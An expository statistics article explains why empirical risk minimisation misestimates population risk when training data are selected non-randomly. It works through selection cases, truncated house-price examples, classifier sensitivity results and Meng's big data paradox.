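# How empirical risk minimisation fails when the training sample is not a random draw from the population

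## Random and non-random training samples

In supervised learning, a branch of machine learning, a developer uses cases with known outcomes to build a rule for predicting the outcomes of new cases. Each case has features $x$ and an outcome $y$. For a house, $x$ might be the floor area, age and district, and $y$ the sale price. For a patient, $x$ might be age and blood pressure, and $y$ whether a treatment had side effects. The developer chooses a class of candidate models, such as all straight lines or all decision trees up to a certain depth, and uses the known cases, called the training sample, to pick one model $f$ from the class. The model's prediction for a new case with features $x$ is $f(x)$.

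Picking a model requires a measure of error. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ puts a number on each prediction: the squared difference between the predicted and the actual price, say, or 1 for a wrong diagnosis and 0 for a right one. The developer wants a model with low population risk, which is the expected loss over the full population on which the model will be in use:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\,[L(y, f(x))]$$

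The expectation runs over the joint distribution $p(x, y)$ of features and outcomes in that population. Nobody knows this distribution, so nobody can compute $R(f)$. The usual substitute is the average loss over the $n$ training cases, the empirical risk:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model in the class with the lowest $\hat{R}(f)$. The principle is very general, and Vapnik, in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, noted that it includes least squares, the standard way to fit a line. He also reported that a five-layer neural network, which other researchers had trained by ERM on 9,709 digits from a US postal database, misread 5.1% of the test digits.

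The average loss over a few thousand cases can approximate the loss over a whole population when the cases are random draws from that population. In Vapnik's statement of the problem, the training cases are independent random draws from a fixed distribution, and the risk is the expected loss under that same distribution. By the law of large numbers, the average loss of any single model then approaches its population risk as $n$ grows. ERM needs a stronger guarantee because it compares many models and could choose one whose training average is low by luck. The average must be close to the population risk for every model in the class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Vapnik gave bounds on how fast this happens, which hold for any distribution as long as the training cases come from the one on which the developer wants low risk.

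Many training samples are not random draws from the population. Takada and Izumi (2025), in *Machine Learning for the Production of Official Statistics*, compared the records of Japan's largest private employment agency with official data on full-time employees who changed jobs. In the second half of 2018, the average age was about 31 in the agency's records and about 40 in the official data, and the shares with a university degree were about 79% and 35%. Employers pay the agency a fee, so its records hold the people whom employers think worth the fee. In medicine, Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis in hospital patients. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States adopted it, and critics later faulted its performance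 outside those systems. More data of the same kind would not have helped, because size does not make a sample representative, as Laforgue and Clémençon (2019) point out in *On Statistical Learning from Biased Training Samples*.

### Where the subject comes from

Econometricians developed the subject in the 1970s, working mostly with survey data from people who chose whether to answer. Winship and Mare (1992), in *Models for Sample Selection Bias*, review that work, including Hausman and Wise's analysis of US income experiments that had enrolled only families below a set income. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treated selection as a fault in the regression equation, much like leaving out a variable, and re-estimated his own model of women's labour supply. He shared the 2000 economics prize for "his development of theory and methods for analyzing selective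 samples" (Nobel Foundation, *The Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences in Memory of Alfred Nobel*). In statistics, Vardi (1985), in *Empirical Distributions in Selection Bias Models*, asked when several non-random samples, each with a known sampling rule, together suffice to recover the population distribution. Gill, Vardi and Wellner (1988), in *Large Sample Theory of Empirical Distributions in Biased Sampling Models*, worked out how his estimator behaves as the samples grow. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought the question into machine learning, arguing that Heckman's procedure applied only to linear regression. Laforgue and Clémençon later combined Vardi's method with ERM and tested the result on data that included a housing dataset made up mainly of cheaper houses. Econometric work continues with *Linear Regression with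 Self-Selection Bias in Polynomial Time* (2026), which studies data in which only the largest of several possible outcomes is visible, an idea that goes back to a 1951 model of how workers choose occupations.

### The selection indicator and the four cases

Zadrozny's notation attaches to every case in the population a third variable $S$, which equals 1 if the case entered the training data and 0 if it did not. The developer sees only the cases with $S = 1$, the selected sample. The selection probability $P(S = 1 \mid x, y)$ is the chance that a case with features $x$ and outcome $y$ gets in. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the selected sample:

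$$p(x, y \mid S = 1) = p(x, y)\,\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(S = 1)}$$

The denominator $P(S = 1)$ is the average selection probability over the population. A group's share of the sample is its share of the population multiplied by the ratio of its selection probability to this average, so groups with an above-average probability are overrepresented. In an example built from a dataset of charity donors, Zadrozny kept donors from the four lower income levels with probability 0.3 and donors from the four upper levels with probability 0.9, for an average of 0.6. The lower levels must therefore have made up half of the donors, and their share of the sample falls to $0.5 \times 0.3 / 0.6$, or a quarter.

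Splitting the formula into two parts shows what selection can alter. One part is the mix of features, and the other is the distribution of the outcome at given features:

$$p(x \mid S = 1) = p(x)\,\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x)}{P(S = 1)} \qquad p(y \mid x, S = 1) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(S = 1 \mid x)}$$

If the selection probability depends on $x$ alone, the fraction in the right-hand equation equals 1, and the relation between $x$ and $y$ is the same in the sample as in the population. If the probability depends on $y$ even when $x$ is known, the two relations differ. Zadrozny distinguished four cases by what selection depends on, and matched three of them to statisticians' terms for missing data.

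| Selection depends on | Condition | What the sample preserves, wherever it has cases | Name in the missing-data literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $P(S=1 \mid x,y) = P(S=1)$ | $p(x, y)$ | Missing completely at random |
| $x$ only | $P(S=1 \mid x,y) = P(S=1 \mid x)$ | $p(y \mid x)$ | Missing at random |
| $y$ only | $P(S=1 \mid x,y) = P(S=1 \mid y)$ | $p(x \mid y)$ | None in Zadrozny's list |
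| Both | No simplification | Neither, in general | Not missing at random |

If a tax office inspects 500 houses chosen by lottery from all the houses in a town, it has a random sample, because the selection does not depend on anything about the houses. ERM works on this sample as Vapnik described.

Zadrozny's example of selection on features is a survey of an animal species in which biologists gather more records in regions that are easier to reach. Suppose $x$ describes the location, including its distance from a road, and the biologists choose sites by that distance without regard to whether the animal lives there. Roadside sites are then overrepresented in the data, but for any given $x$ the chance of finding the animal is the same as in the population. Machine learning researchers also call this covariate shift.

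Medical researchers select on the outcome alone when they run a case-control study. They recruit people with and without a disease at very different rates, so those with a disease that affects one person in a thousand may make up half the sample. A price ceiling on a housing dataset also selects on the outcome alone, in this case price. It excludes more large houses than small ones, but only because large houses tend to cost more. Among houses of equal price, size does not affect which are included.

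Wages are the standard example of selection on both the features and the label. An analyst can observe a woman's wage only if she has a job. Whether she takes one depends on features such as the age of her children and, as Winship and Mare explain, on what she could expect to earn.

The missing-data names come from Rubin's 1976 work on missing values and fit whole missing cases a little awkwardly. *Active Feature Acquisition With Incomplete Training Data* (2026) formally defines a feature value as missing "at random" when the chance of its absence may depend on the available features but not on the missing ones. A sample with cases missing at random may therefore be very different from a random sample. Even then, according to *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026), selection on features stops being ignorable once the target is a quantity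 for the whole population, such as the prevalence of an infection. Population risk is such a quantity. The same paper's definition also fills the blank cell in the table. Data are not missing at random when selection depends on unobserved values, such as the price of a house that never entered the records.

Which case applies depends on which variables the developer has included in $x$. Zadrozny regarded selection on features as the most important case for classifiers in practice, and argued that assuming it is at least more realistic than assuming no selection. But the assumption holds only if $x$ includes every variable that affects selection. In her example of predicting a treatment's side effects, $x$ must include everything the doctors considered when deciding whom to treat, even items with no direct effect on the side effects. If the doctors used a frailty score that is missing from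 the dataset, and frail patients suffer more side effects, selection depends on $y$ given the recorded $x$. The same doubt applies to Takada and Izumi's treatment of the agency's records as covariate shift, where the outcome is a wage rise of more than 10% after the job change. An employer who pays a fee to hire someone may well also offer that person a bigger raise, for reasons that age and education do not capture. Liu and colleagues assume, more pessimistically, that the developer has population data on some causes of selection (income and education, in their illustration) but not on others (disability).

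### Rare cases and absent cases

A very small selection probability calls for a different remedy than a selection probability of zero. *Towards a holistic understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (2026) distinguishes selection that leaves out points with some probability from selection that leaves a whole region unobserved.

Under ERM, each group influences the fitted model in proportion to its share of the sample. *BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), a study of automated scoring for English-language learners, derives this result. A group that makes up 1% of the training sample and 20% of the population therefore has too little influence. Still, a sample of 10,000 contains 100 of its members and a sample of a million contains 10,000, enough to learn a good deal about them. A group with selection probability zero contributes nothing at any sample size, and predictions for it depend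 entirely on the form of the model that the developer chose. Theorists rule this out by assumption. Zadrozny requires $P(S = 1 \mid x) > 0$ for all $x$, and Liu and colleagues assume common support, meaning that any case that can occur in the population can also occur in the sample.

The US consumer price index once took its house prices from a non-random sample of sales, those with mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration (FHA), which would not insure a mortgage above a ceiling. In *Sample Truncation in FHA Data*, Greenlees reports that the median price of new houses sold in 1978 was $40,400 in the FHA data and $55,700 overall. Houses at $60,000 or more made up 4% of FHA sales and 42% of all sales, while houses between $30,000 and $39,999 made up 41% of FHA sales and 14% of all sales. Dividing each band's sample share by its population share shows that a house in the cheaper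 band was about thirty times as likely to enter the data as one in the top band. Some expensive houses still entered the data because buyers could stay under the ceiling by making a larger down payment. Under the $45,000 ceiling of 1974 to 1977, they had to put down at least 25% on a $60,000 house and 40% on a $75,000 one.

Other records leave out every case above a cutoff. The data behind *An autoregressive approach to house price modeling* (2011) exclude homes too expensive for a conventional mortgage. The Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) publishes an official US house price index. According to FHFA (2024), it adds county sales records to one version of the index only when the price is below the annual loan limit, and then uses that version to adjust the limit.

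Selection does not always do much damage. *Tradeoffs are Domain Dependent* (2026), a study of property tax assessment, compared homes that had sold with all assessed homes and found no significant differences in key characteristics. It then weighted each sale in ten counties by the inverse of the share of homes in its neighbourhood that sell in a year. All but one of the estimates kept their sign, and 80% kept their statistical significance. This is fairly reassuring, though a weight shared by a whole neighbourhood cannot account for selection by price within it. By contrast, *Selection bias in housing price indexes* found that in Florida between 2002 and 2020, an index limited to homes that sold at least twice significantly exaggerated price swings.

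### The example population

Real datasets seldom come with a known selection probability, so it helps to have an invented population in which everything is known. In the example population, house size $x$ and price $y$ each follow a standard normal distribution, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Their correlation is 0.707. Size therefore accounts for half of the variance in price ($0.707^2 = 0.5$), and the true relation is

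$$y = 0.707\,x + e$$

where $e$ is normal noise, independent of $x$, with variance 0.5. It stands for everything other than size that moves the price. A straight line is a well-specified model here, which means that the class of straight lines contains the true relation. Real house prices are skewed, and Greenlees, like many analysts, worked with their logarithm. One can read $y$ as the logarithm of price without changing anything else, because a house below the median price is also below the median log price.

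The records include a house only if its price is below the median, that is, if $y < 0$. The selection probability is 1 for these houses and 0 for all others, and $P(S = 1) = 1/2$, so the selection formula becomes

$$p(x, y \mid S = 1) = \begin{cases} 2\,p(x, y) & \text{if } y < 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } y \geq 0 \end{cases}$$

Leaving out every house that sold above the median price is truncation, which means selection that removes every case on one side of a cutoff. The selection here depends only on the price $y$. Houses of every size can still enter the records, since a large house on a bad street may sell for less than the median.

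## Why the training average measures the wrong risk

### What the average converges to

ERM uses a model's average training loss to estimate its population risk. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains why this works on random draws. Any new case could have been in the sample in place of one that was, so the average loss of a rule chosen in advance equals its true loss in expectation. Cases are no longer interchangeable in this way when some are more likely to be selected than others. If the records mostly hold cheap houses, for example, an expensive house did not have the same chance of being included.

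What the average then estimates follows from the selection formula. Fix a model $f$. The training cases are independent draws from $p(x, y \mid S = 1)$, so by the law of large numbers the average loss approaches the expected loss among selected cases, which we can write as $R_S(f)$:

$$\hat{R}(f) \;\to\; R_S(f) = \mathbb{E}[L(y, f(x)) \mid S = 1] = \mathbb{E}\left[L(y, f(x))\,\frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y)}{P(S = 1)}\right]$$

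The expectation on the far right runs over the whole population, with each case's loss weighted in proportion to its chance of entering the sample. A case with twice the average selection probability therefore counts double, and one that cannot be selected does not count. Vapnik's uniform convergence still holds, since it applies to any distribution that supplies the training cases, but here that distribution is the selected one. ERM therefore converges to the best model in its class for the selected cases. Zadrozny likewise describes a learner under selection as minimising $\mathbb{E}[L \mid S = 1]$ instead of the population risk.

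The distance between the two risks has a simple form. Because $S$ is either 0 or 1, $\mathbb{E}[L \mid S = 1]$ equals $\mathbb{E}[S L] / P(S = 1)$, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}[L]$ gives

$$R_S(f) - R(f) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(S, L)}{P(S = 1)}$$

So the training average matches a model's population risk only if selection is uncorrelated with that model's loss. The gap between them misleads ERM because it differs from model to model. If it were the same for every model in the class, their ranking would not change. The training average understates risk most for models whose errors fall on cases that rarely enter the sample. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (2024) constructs an example with two predictors that have equal risk on the training distribution. One of them concentrates its errors on the cases that matter in use, and ERM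 may still choose it.

The Epic Sepsis Model is a real example of this kind of gap. According to *Learning from a Biased Sample* (Sahoo, Lei and Wager, 2022), the model's developer reported an AUC of 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Outside researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 on patients at Michigan Medicine. A follow-up analysis suggested that differences between the hospitals' patients may explain the drop.

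### One prediction for two districts

Suppose a town has two districts with equally many houses. Every house in the west sells for 200 thousand and every house in the east for 600 thousand. A developer's training sample includes 90% of the western houses and 10% of the eastern ones, so 90% of the houses in the sample are western. The loss is the squared error, and the model class contains only constants, so the developer must predict the same price for every house.

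The constant with the lowest average squared error is the mean, so ERM picks the sample mean, $0.9 \times 200 + 0.1 \times 600 = 240$. The town mean is 400. The average loss of predicting 240 is $0.9 \times 40^2 + 0.1 \times 360^2 = 14{,}400$ in the sample and $0.5 \times 40^2 + 0.5 \times 360^2 = 65{,}600$ over the whole town.

| Prediction, in thousands | Average loss in the sample | Average loss in the town |
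|---|---|---|
| 240 for every house | 14,400 | 65,600 |
| 400 for every house | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| 200 in the west, 600 in the east | 0 | 0 |

After taking square roots, the developer believes the typical error is 120 thousand when it is 256 thousand. The loss of 65,600 has two parts. Any single price would have a loss of at least 40,000, because prices differ between the districts. Choosing the price from the wrong mix of houses adds $160^2 = 25{,}600$.

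If the model can use the district as a feature, ERM on the same data chooses 200 for the west and 600 for the east, and both are correct. Western houses still outnumber eastern ones nine to one, but they no longer affect the eastern price. The earlier failure therefore came from the biased sample and the one-price model together.

Selection can also cause errors that a richer model would not fix. A model fitted to a selected sample generally goes wrong for three reasons, which often occur together. The model class may be too simple to fit every case well, so ERM favours the common ones. Some kinds of case may be so rare in the sample, or absent from it, that the data provide little or no information about them. Or selection may depend on the outcome, in which case even a perfect fit to the sample gives the wrong relation between $x$ and $y$.

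### Models that are too simple

Selection on features leaves $p(y \mid x)$ unchanged, so a model class that contains the true relation has one member that is best for every mix of inputs, and ERM will find it given enough data. For regression, *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states that if the class contains the true average outcome at each $x$, ordinary ERM on the training data converges to the model with the lowest risk on the test data. If the class does not contain it, the best model for one mix of inputs can be a poor one for another.

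*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) shows that maximum likelihood is minimax optimal for well-specified parametric models under this kind of selection, meaning that no other method has a better worst-case error. Maximum likelihood is ERM with the negative log-probability of the outcome as its loss. Importance weighting, which counts the under-represented cases more heavily, therefore cannot improve on ERM's worst-case error here. The paper also finds settings in which a weighted version does better when the model is misspecified.

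An experiment by Matthias Hein, in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, shows how badly a misspecified model can fail. Hein placed two classes on four squares arranged like a small chessboard, with no noise in the labels. One square held 10% of the training cases and 70% of the test cases. He then trained two support vector machines, classifiers that look for the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. Each was trained on 200 cases, but one could draw only straight boundaries and the other could draw curved ones. The straight-line version misclassified 28.8% of cases from the training distribution and 72.4% from the test distribution, far worse than tossing a coin. The flexible version's error rose from 5.3% to 7.9%. No straight line can get all four squares right, so a linear model fits the crowded squares at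 the expense of thinly populated ones, and in this design one of those held most of the test cases.

Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of the same book, concludes that there is nothing special to model when only the mix of inputs changes. If a model describes how a person's lung cancer risk depends on that person's smoking, other people's smoking habits should not affect the prediction. In his view, methods that adjust for the mix fit a simple model to one region of a complicated relation. That can save computation, but a better model of the whole relation would work just as well. This seems right, but in practice developers often have to use simple models because they have little data or need a model that people can understand.

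#### Local and global learners

Zadrozny tried to sort learning methods by whether selection on features harms them. She called a learner local if its output, as the training sample grows, depends only on $P(y \mid x)$, and global if it also depends on $P(x)$. Selection on features changes only $P(x)$, so with enough training data it should affect only global learners.

She classed logistic regression as local because it models $P(y \mid x)$ directly. She generated 1,000 points from a logistic curve, kept mostly those with high $x$, and recovered the same curve. She also classed the hard-margin support vector machine, which allows no training errors, as local. Its boundary depends on where the classes come closest, and the number of cases elsewhere makes no difference. She classed the soft-margin version as global because it adds up a penalty for each training error, which gives densely sampled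 regions more weight. She also classed decision trees as global, along with naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent of one another given the class. But in her test on census data, a decision tree learner did very well on the biased sample. She suggested that the tree's choice of splits is biased but its estimates within each final group are not.

In reply, *An Improved Categorization of Classifier's Sensitivity on Sample Selection Bias*, by Fan, Davidson and colleagues including Zadrozny herself, argued that the original division rested on two hidden assumptions. The division assumed that the model class contained the true relation for learners it called local, as it does when logistic regression is fitted to data from a logistic curve, but not for learners it called global. Without these assumptions, the paper argued, almost any learner can be local on one dataset and global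 on another.

The naive Bayes experiment used 100 synthetic datasets of 1,000 cases with 20 yes-or-no features. One feature determined the chance of each class, and a different feature determined the chance of selection. Naive Bayes was as accurate after biased training as after unbiased training. Decision trees passed a similar test, in which ten features affected the class and one of the other ten controlled selection.

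Their evidence in the other direction is more mixed. They trained classifiers to tell pairs of newsgroup topics apart, splitting the posts either by date, which biased the training sample, or at random. For the pair of the Middle East and guns, the decision tree's error rose from 10.5% under the random split to 20.3% under the biased one. Logistic regression's error changed by at most half a percentage point on each of the six pairs, and on four of them it was slightly lower with the biased data. The logistic model is surely misspecified for this text, so misspecification makes damage from selection possible but does not guarantee it.

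Still, the reply is the better account. Hein reached a similar position through theory, correcting Zadrozny's statement about support vector machines. If they are flexible enough to approach the best possible classifier on any distribution, the effect of selection on features disappears as the sample grows. Otherwise, it may persist. However, as Fan and colleagues admit, a developer can rarely check whether a given model class contains the true model.

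### Regions with few cases or none

The long-run result may need a very large sample to hold. Zadrozny notes that even a local learner makes noisier estimates where the selection probability is low, because it has fewer cases there. In the example population, where the records include only houses below the median price, about 0.05% ($0.0228^2$) of recorded houses are more than two standard deviations larger than average. A sample of 10,000 recorded houses would include about 5 of them on average, compared with 228 in a random sample of the same size.

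When selection excludes a region completely, the form of the model determines the predictions there. Suppose the records from the example population now leave out every house larger than average, whatever its price. The relation among the remaining houses is still $y = 0.707x + e$, so a straight line fitted to them recovers the slope and correctly predicts 1.41 for a house of size 2. A learner that averages the prices of the most similar recorded houses predicts about 0 for that house and for every other house above average size. Its population risk is 0.75, while the line's is 0.5, the variance of the noise. The line does better only because the true relation happens to be linear. If the relation had bent upwards at $x = 0$, the developer could not have discovered this from the records.

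### Selection on the outcome

Online health surveys show how selection can depend on the outcome. According to Sahoo and colleagues, the US Household Pulse Survey gave implausibly high rates of anxiety and depression during the pandemic compared with a telephone survey. The researchers who found the discrepancy suspect that online respondents differed in psychological characteristics that the survey did not measure. If so, people with the same recorded age, sex and district had different chances of entering the data depending on the outcome a model would have to predict.

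By the selection formula, a learner then sees $p(y \mid x)$ multiplied by $P(S = 1 \mid x, y) / P(S = 1 \mid x)$. For an outcome with two classes, writing this out for $y = 1$ and for $y = 0$ and dividing one by the other removes the common denominator:

$$\frac{P(y = 1 \mid x, S = 1)}{P(y = 0 \mid x, S = 1)} = \frac{P(y = 1 \mid x)}{P(y = 0 \mid x)} \times \frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 1)}{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 0)}$$

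Selection multiplies the odds of a class by the ratio of its selection probability to that of the other class. Suppose people with an illness are three times as likely as healthy people to visit the clinic that supplies the data. In a group of people alike in all recorded features, 20% of whom are ill, the true odds of illness are 1 to 4. The odds in the sample are 3 to 4, so a good learner will estimate a 43% chance of illness. If 30% of the group are ill, the true odds are 3 to 7, the sample odds are 9 to 7, and the learner will estimate 56%.

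Both probabilities are wrong, but a classifier that outputs only "ill" or "healthy" still correctly labels the first group "healthy". It wrongly labels the second group "ill". With a ratio of three, the label is wrong for exactly the groups whose true chance of illness is between 25% and 50%.

Hein turned this into an exact condition. He defined a selection index

$$s(x) = \frac{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 1) - P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 0)}{P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 1) + P(S = 1 \mid x, y = 0)}$$

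which is 0 when both classes have the same chance of selection and approaches 1 or −1 as one class crowds out the other. Let $m(x) = 2P(y = 1 \mid x, S = 1) - 1$, which is positive when the sample favours class 1. The best classifier for the sample agrees with the best classifier for the population at $x$ if and only if

$$|m(x)| \geq \mathrm{sign}(m(x))\, s(x)$$

In the clinic example, $s(x) = 0.5$ everywhere. When "healthy" is the more likely label in the sample, the right-hand side is negative and the verdict always holds. When "ill" is more likely, the verdict holds only if the chance of illness in the sample is at least 75%. So selection on the outcome leaves the best classifier unchanged if the two selection probabilities are equal near the decision boundary, however much they differ where the answer is clear.

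Hein also bounded the increase in error rate when the condition fails. If $s(x)$ never exceeds $\delta$ in size, selection raises the error rate by at most $\delta$ times the share of the population for which $|m(x)| < \delta$. In the clinic example, if 10% of the population has a sample chance of illness between 25% and 75%, selection can add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate.

Both results require each class to have some chance of selection at every $x$. A price ceiling violates this requirement. If the task is to predict whether a house sells above the median price, and the records only include houses sold at or below the median, the sample has no examples of the "above" class.

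Rome and Kreisel, in *Risk Minimization Under Sampling Bias Arising from Customer Interactions*, analyse a milder case from the internet provider Comcast, which can measure a customer's Wi-Fi at any time but learns whether the customer has a problem only when the customer calls. They assume that customers with a problem are at least as likely to call as those without one, and that among customers without a problem the Wi-Fi measurements have no bearing on who calls. A problem is therefore at least as likely among callers as among all customers with the same measurements, so the best classifier for the callers can err only by raising too many alarms. If calling also becomes more likely only once a problem is more probable than not, that classifier is the best one for all customers too. In their simulations, when calls rose with even the slightest chance of a problem, the log loss, which penalises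 confident wrong probabilities, was 0.82 for the best model of the callers and 0.66 for the best model of everyone. When calls rose only above a 60% chance, the two losses were equal to two decimals.

They also prove that the loss over all customers is at most $P(S = 1) / P(S = 1 \mid y = 0)$ times the loss among callers. The same reasoning applies to other samples. In the two districts, the eastern houses' share of the town is five times their share of the sample, and the western houses' share of the town is smaller than their share of the sample, so the true loss is at most $5 \times 14{,}400 = 72{,}000$. The actual figure was 65,600. A training loss close to zero therefore means that the true loss is also small, provided no group is badly under-represented. Under truncation the ratio is infinite, so there is no ceiling.

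#### A perfectly flexible learner on truncated prices

When the outcome is a number, any change in $p(y \mid x)$ can move the average outcome at $x$, even a change too small to alter a predicted class. Suppose a learner flexible enough to match any curve is trained on the example population, but only on records of houses below the median price. As the number of records grows, its prediction for size $x$ converges to the average price of the recorded houses of that size, $\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, y < 0]$.

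Among all houses of size $x$, price is normal with mean $0.707x$ and standard deviation 0.707. The cutoff at 0 therefore lies $x$ standard deviations below the mean. The average of the part of a normal distribution below a cutoff is the mean minus the standard deviation times the ratio of the density at the cutoff to the probability of falling below it, so

$$\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, y < 0] = 0.707\left(x - \frac{\varphi(x)}{\Phi(-x)}\right)$$

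where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $-x$. That probability is also the share of houses of size $x$ that enter the records. For $x = 2$ the density is 0.0540 and the probability 0.0228, their ratio is 2.37, and the prediction is $0.707 \times (2 - 2.37) = -0.26$. The true average price of such houses is 1.41.

| Size $x$ | Share of these houses in the records | True average price | Learner's prediction |
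|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 97.7% | −1.41 | −1.45 |
| −1 | 84.1% | −0.71 | −0.91 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.00 | −0.56 |
| 1 | 15.9% | 0.71 | −0.37 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.41 | −0.26 |

The predictions are nearly right for small houses, most of which are in the records, but they get worse as the houses get larger. They never rise above 0, because no recorded price is above 0.

Over the whole population, the learner's error on a house is the noise $e$ plus $0.707\,\varphi(x)/\Phi(-x)$. The average of $(\varphi(x)/\Phi(-x))^2$ is 1.19, so the population risk is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 1.19$, or about 1.10. On the recorded houses, the learner's average loss is only about a quarter. Always guessing the population's average price, regardless of size, would give a population risk of 1.0, and the best possible predictor has a risk of 0.5. But a developer with only these records would not know the population average. Always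 guessing the average recorded price, −0.80, gives a population risk of 1.64.

### Why a larger sample does not help

All of these limits assume unlimited data, so more data of the same kind only brings ERM closer to them. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that shows what size can and cannot do. Take a finite population and any quantity attached to its members, and let $q$ be the fraction of members in the data. Then

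$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1 - q}{q}} \times \sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the quantity in the population and $\rho$ is the correlation, across the population, between the quantity and being in the data. It is the covariance formula for $R_S(f) - R(f)$ with the covariance split into its factors. The identity is pure algebra and assumes nothing about how the data arose.

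If the quantity is a model's loss, the left-hand side of the identity is the error in the training average. For the prediction of 240 in the two districts, the loss has a standard deviation of 64,000 and its correlation with selection is −0.8. The records cover half the houses, so the square root is 1. The identity gives $-0.8 \times 1 \times 64{,}000 = -51{,}200$, which is the training average of 14,400 minus the population average of 65,600. If the records covered only 1% of the houses, with the same nine-to-one mix, the correlation would be about −0.08, but the square root would be almost 10 and the error would still be about −51,200. A small correlation can therefore produce a large error when the data cover a small part of the population.

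Random sampling works because it keeps the correlation extremely small, at a typical size of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ in a population of $N$. Without it, Meng calculates, a dataset is worth roughly

$$\frac{q}{1 - q} \times \frac{1}{\rho^2}$$

random cases. With a correlation of 0.05, records on half of a population are worth at most 400 random cases, even if the half consists of 115 million American voters. Records on 80% of the population would be worth about 1,600.

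Meng's main case is the 2016 US presidential election. In a large survey, the correlation between responding and intending to vote for Donald Trump was about −0.005. Suppose 1% of eligible voters, some 2.3 million people, had reported their preference with a correlation of that size. The estimate would be off by about 2.5 percentage points, which is the typical error of a random sample of 400. But the usual formula for the margin of error treats the 2.3 million as a random sample, and the standard error it gives is so small that the estimate would be about 76 standard errors from the truth. Meng calls this the big data paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves".

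Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, reproduced the effect with conversations in which people had rated every response from a language model on a scale of 1 to 100, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses that the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear, and analysed them as if they were random. When they sampled 5% of the responses, the correlation between selection and rating was 0.029. The error persisted as the samples grew, and intervals that should have contained the true average 95% of the time did so much less often.

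An analyst cannot estimate the correlation in Meng's identity from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has $S = 1$ and a correlation needs both values of $S$. Otherwise, the analyst could compute the error and subtract it. Meng could estimate the correlation for 2016 only because the official election count gave him the population average.

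## Linear and logistic models

For a linear model with one feature, a short calculation gives the exact effect of selection on ERM. Least squares picks the line with the lowest average squared error on the training data. With unlimited data, the slope of that line is

$$b_S = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, y \mid S = 1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x \mid S = 1)}$$

Suppose the true relation in the population is $y = \alpha + \beta x + e$, where the noise $e$ averages zero at every value of $x$. Substituting this into the formula gives

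$$b_S = \beta + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, e \mid S = 1)}{\mathrm{Var}(x \mid S = 1)}$$

The fitted slope is therefore correct only if the noise is uncorrelated with $x$ among the selected cases.

### Selection on features when the model is right

If selection depends only on size, the noise among the recorded houses still averages zero at every size, so the covariance is zero and the fitted slope converges to $\beta$. Winship and Mare give the example of an income study that excludes people with a lot of schooling. The estimated effect of schooling is still unbiased for everyone else if each extra year adds the same amount throughout the range.

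Selection on features does make the estimate noisier. Hou and Zheng (2026), in *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift*, derive the expected population error of a line fitted to $n$ selected cases. For one feature it is approximately

$$\sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left[1 + \frac{v}{v_S} + \frac{(\mu - \mu_S)^2}{v_S}\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise, $\mu$ and $v$ are the feature's mean and variance in the population, and $\mu_S$ and $v_S$ are its mean and variance in the sample. In a random sample the bracket equals 2. It grows if the sample covers a narrow range of $x$ or sits far from the population's centre.

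If the records from the example population leave out every house larger than average, size has a mean of −0.80 and a variance of 0.363 in the records, and the bracket is 5.5. The developer then needs 2.75 times as many records as in a random sample to get an equally good line. If the records hold only houses within half a standard deviation of the average size, the variance is 0.081, the bracket is 13.4 and the factor is 6.7. The increase in error is modest in absolute terms. With 1,000 records of smaller-than-average houses, the expected population error is 0.503, compared with 0.501 for a random sample and 0.500 for the true line.

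With many features the cost can be much larger. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* bounds the excess risk, meaning the risk above that of the true model, by a multiple of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(I_T\, I_S^{-1})}{n}$$

up to a logarithmic factor. $I_S$ and $I_T$ are Fisher information matrices, which measure how precisely a typical case from the sample and from the population pins down the coefficients. The paper works this out for a linear regression on $d$ features that are independent standard normals in the sample. If the population has the same spread but its centre lies a distance $a$ away, the trace is $a^2 + d$. With 100 features, a distance of 10 doubles the excess risk and a distance of 30 multiplies it by ten. The sample size at which the bound starts to apply also rises, from the order of $d$ cases for a small shift to the order of $d^3$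 for a large one.

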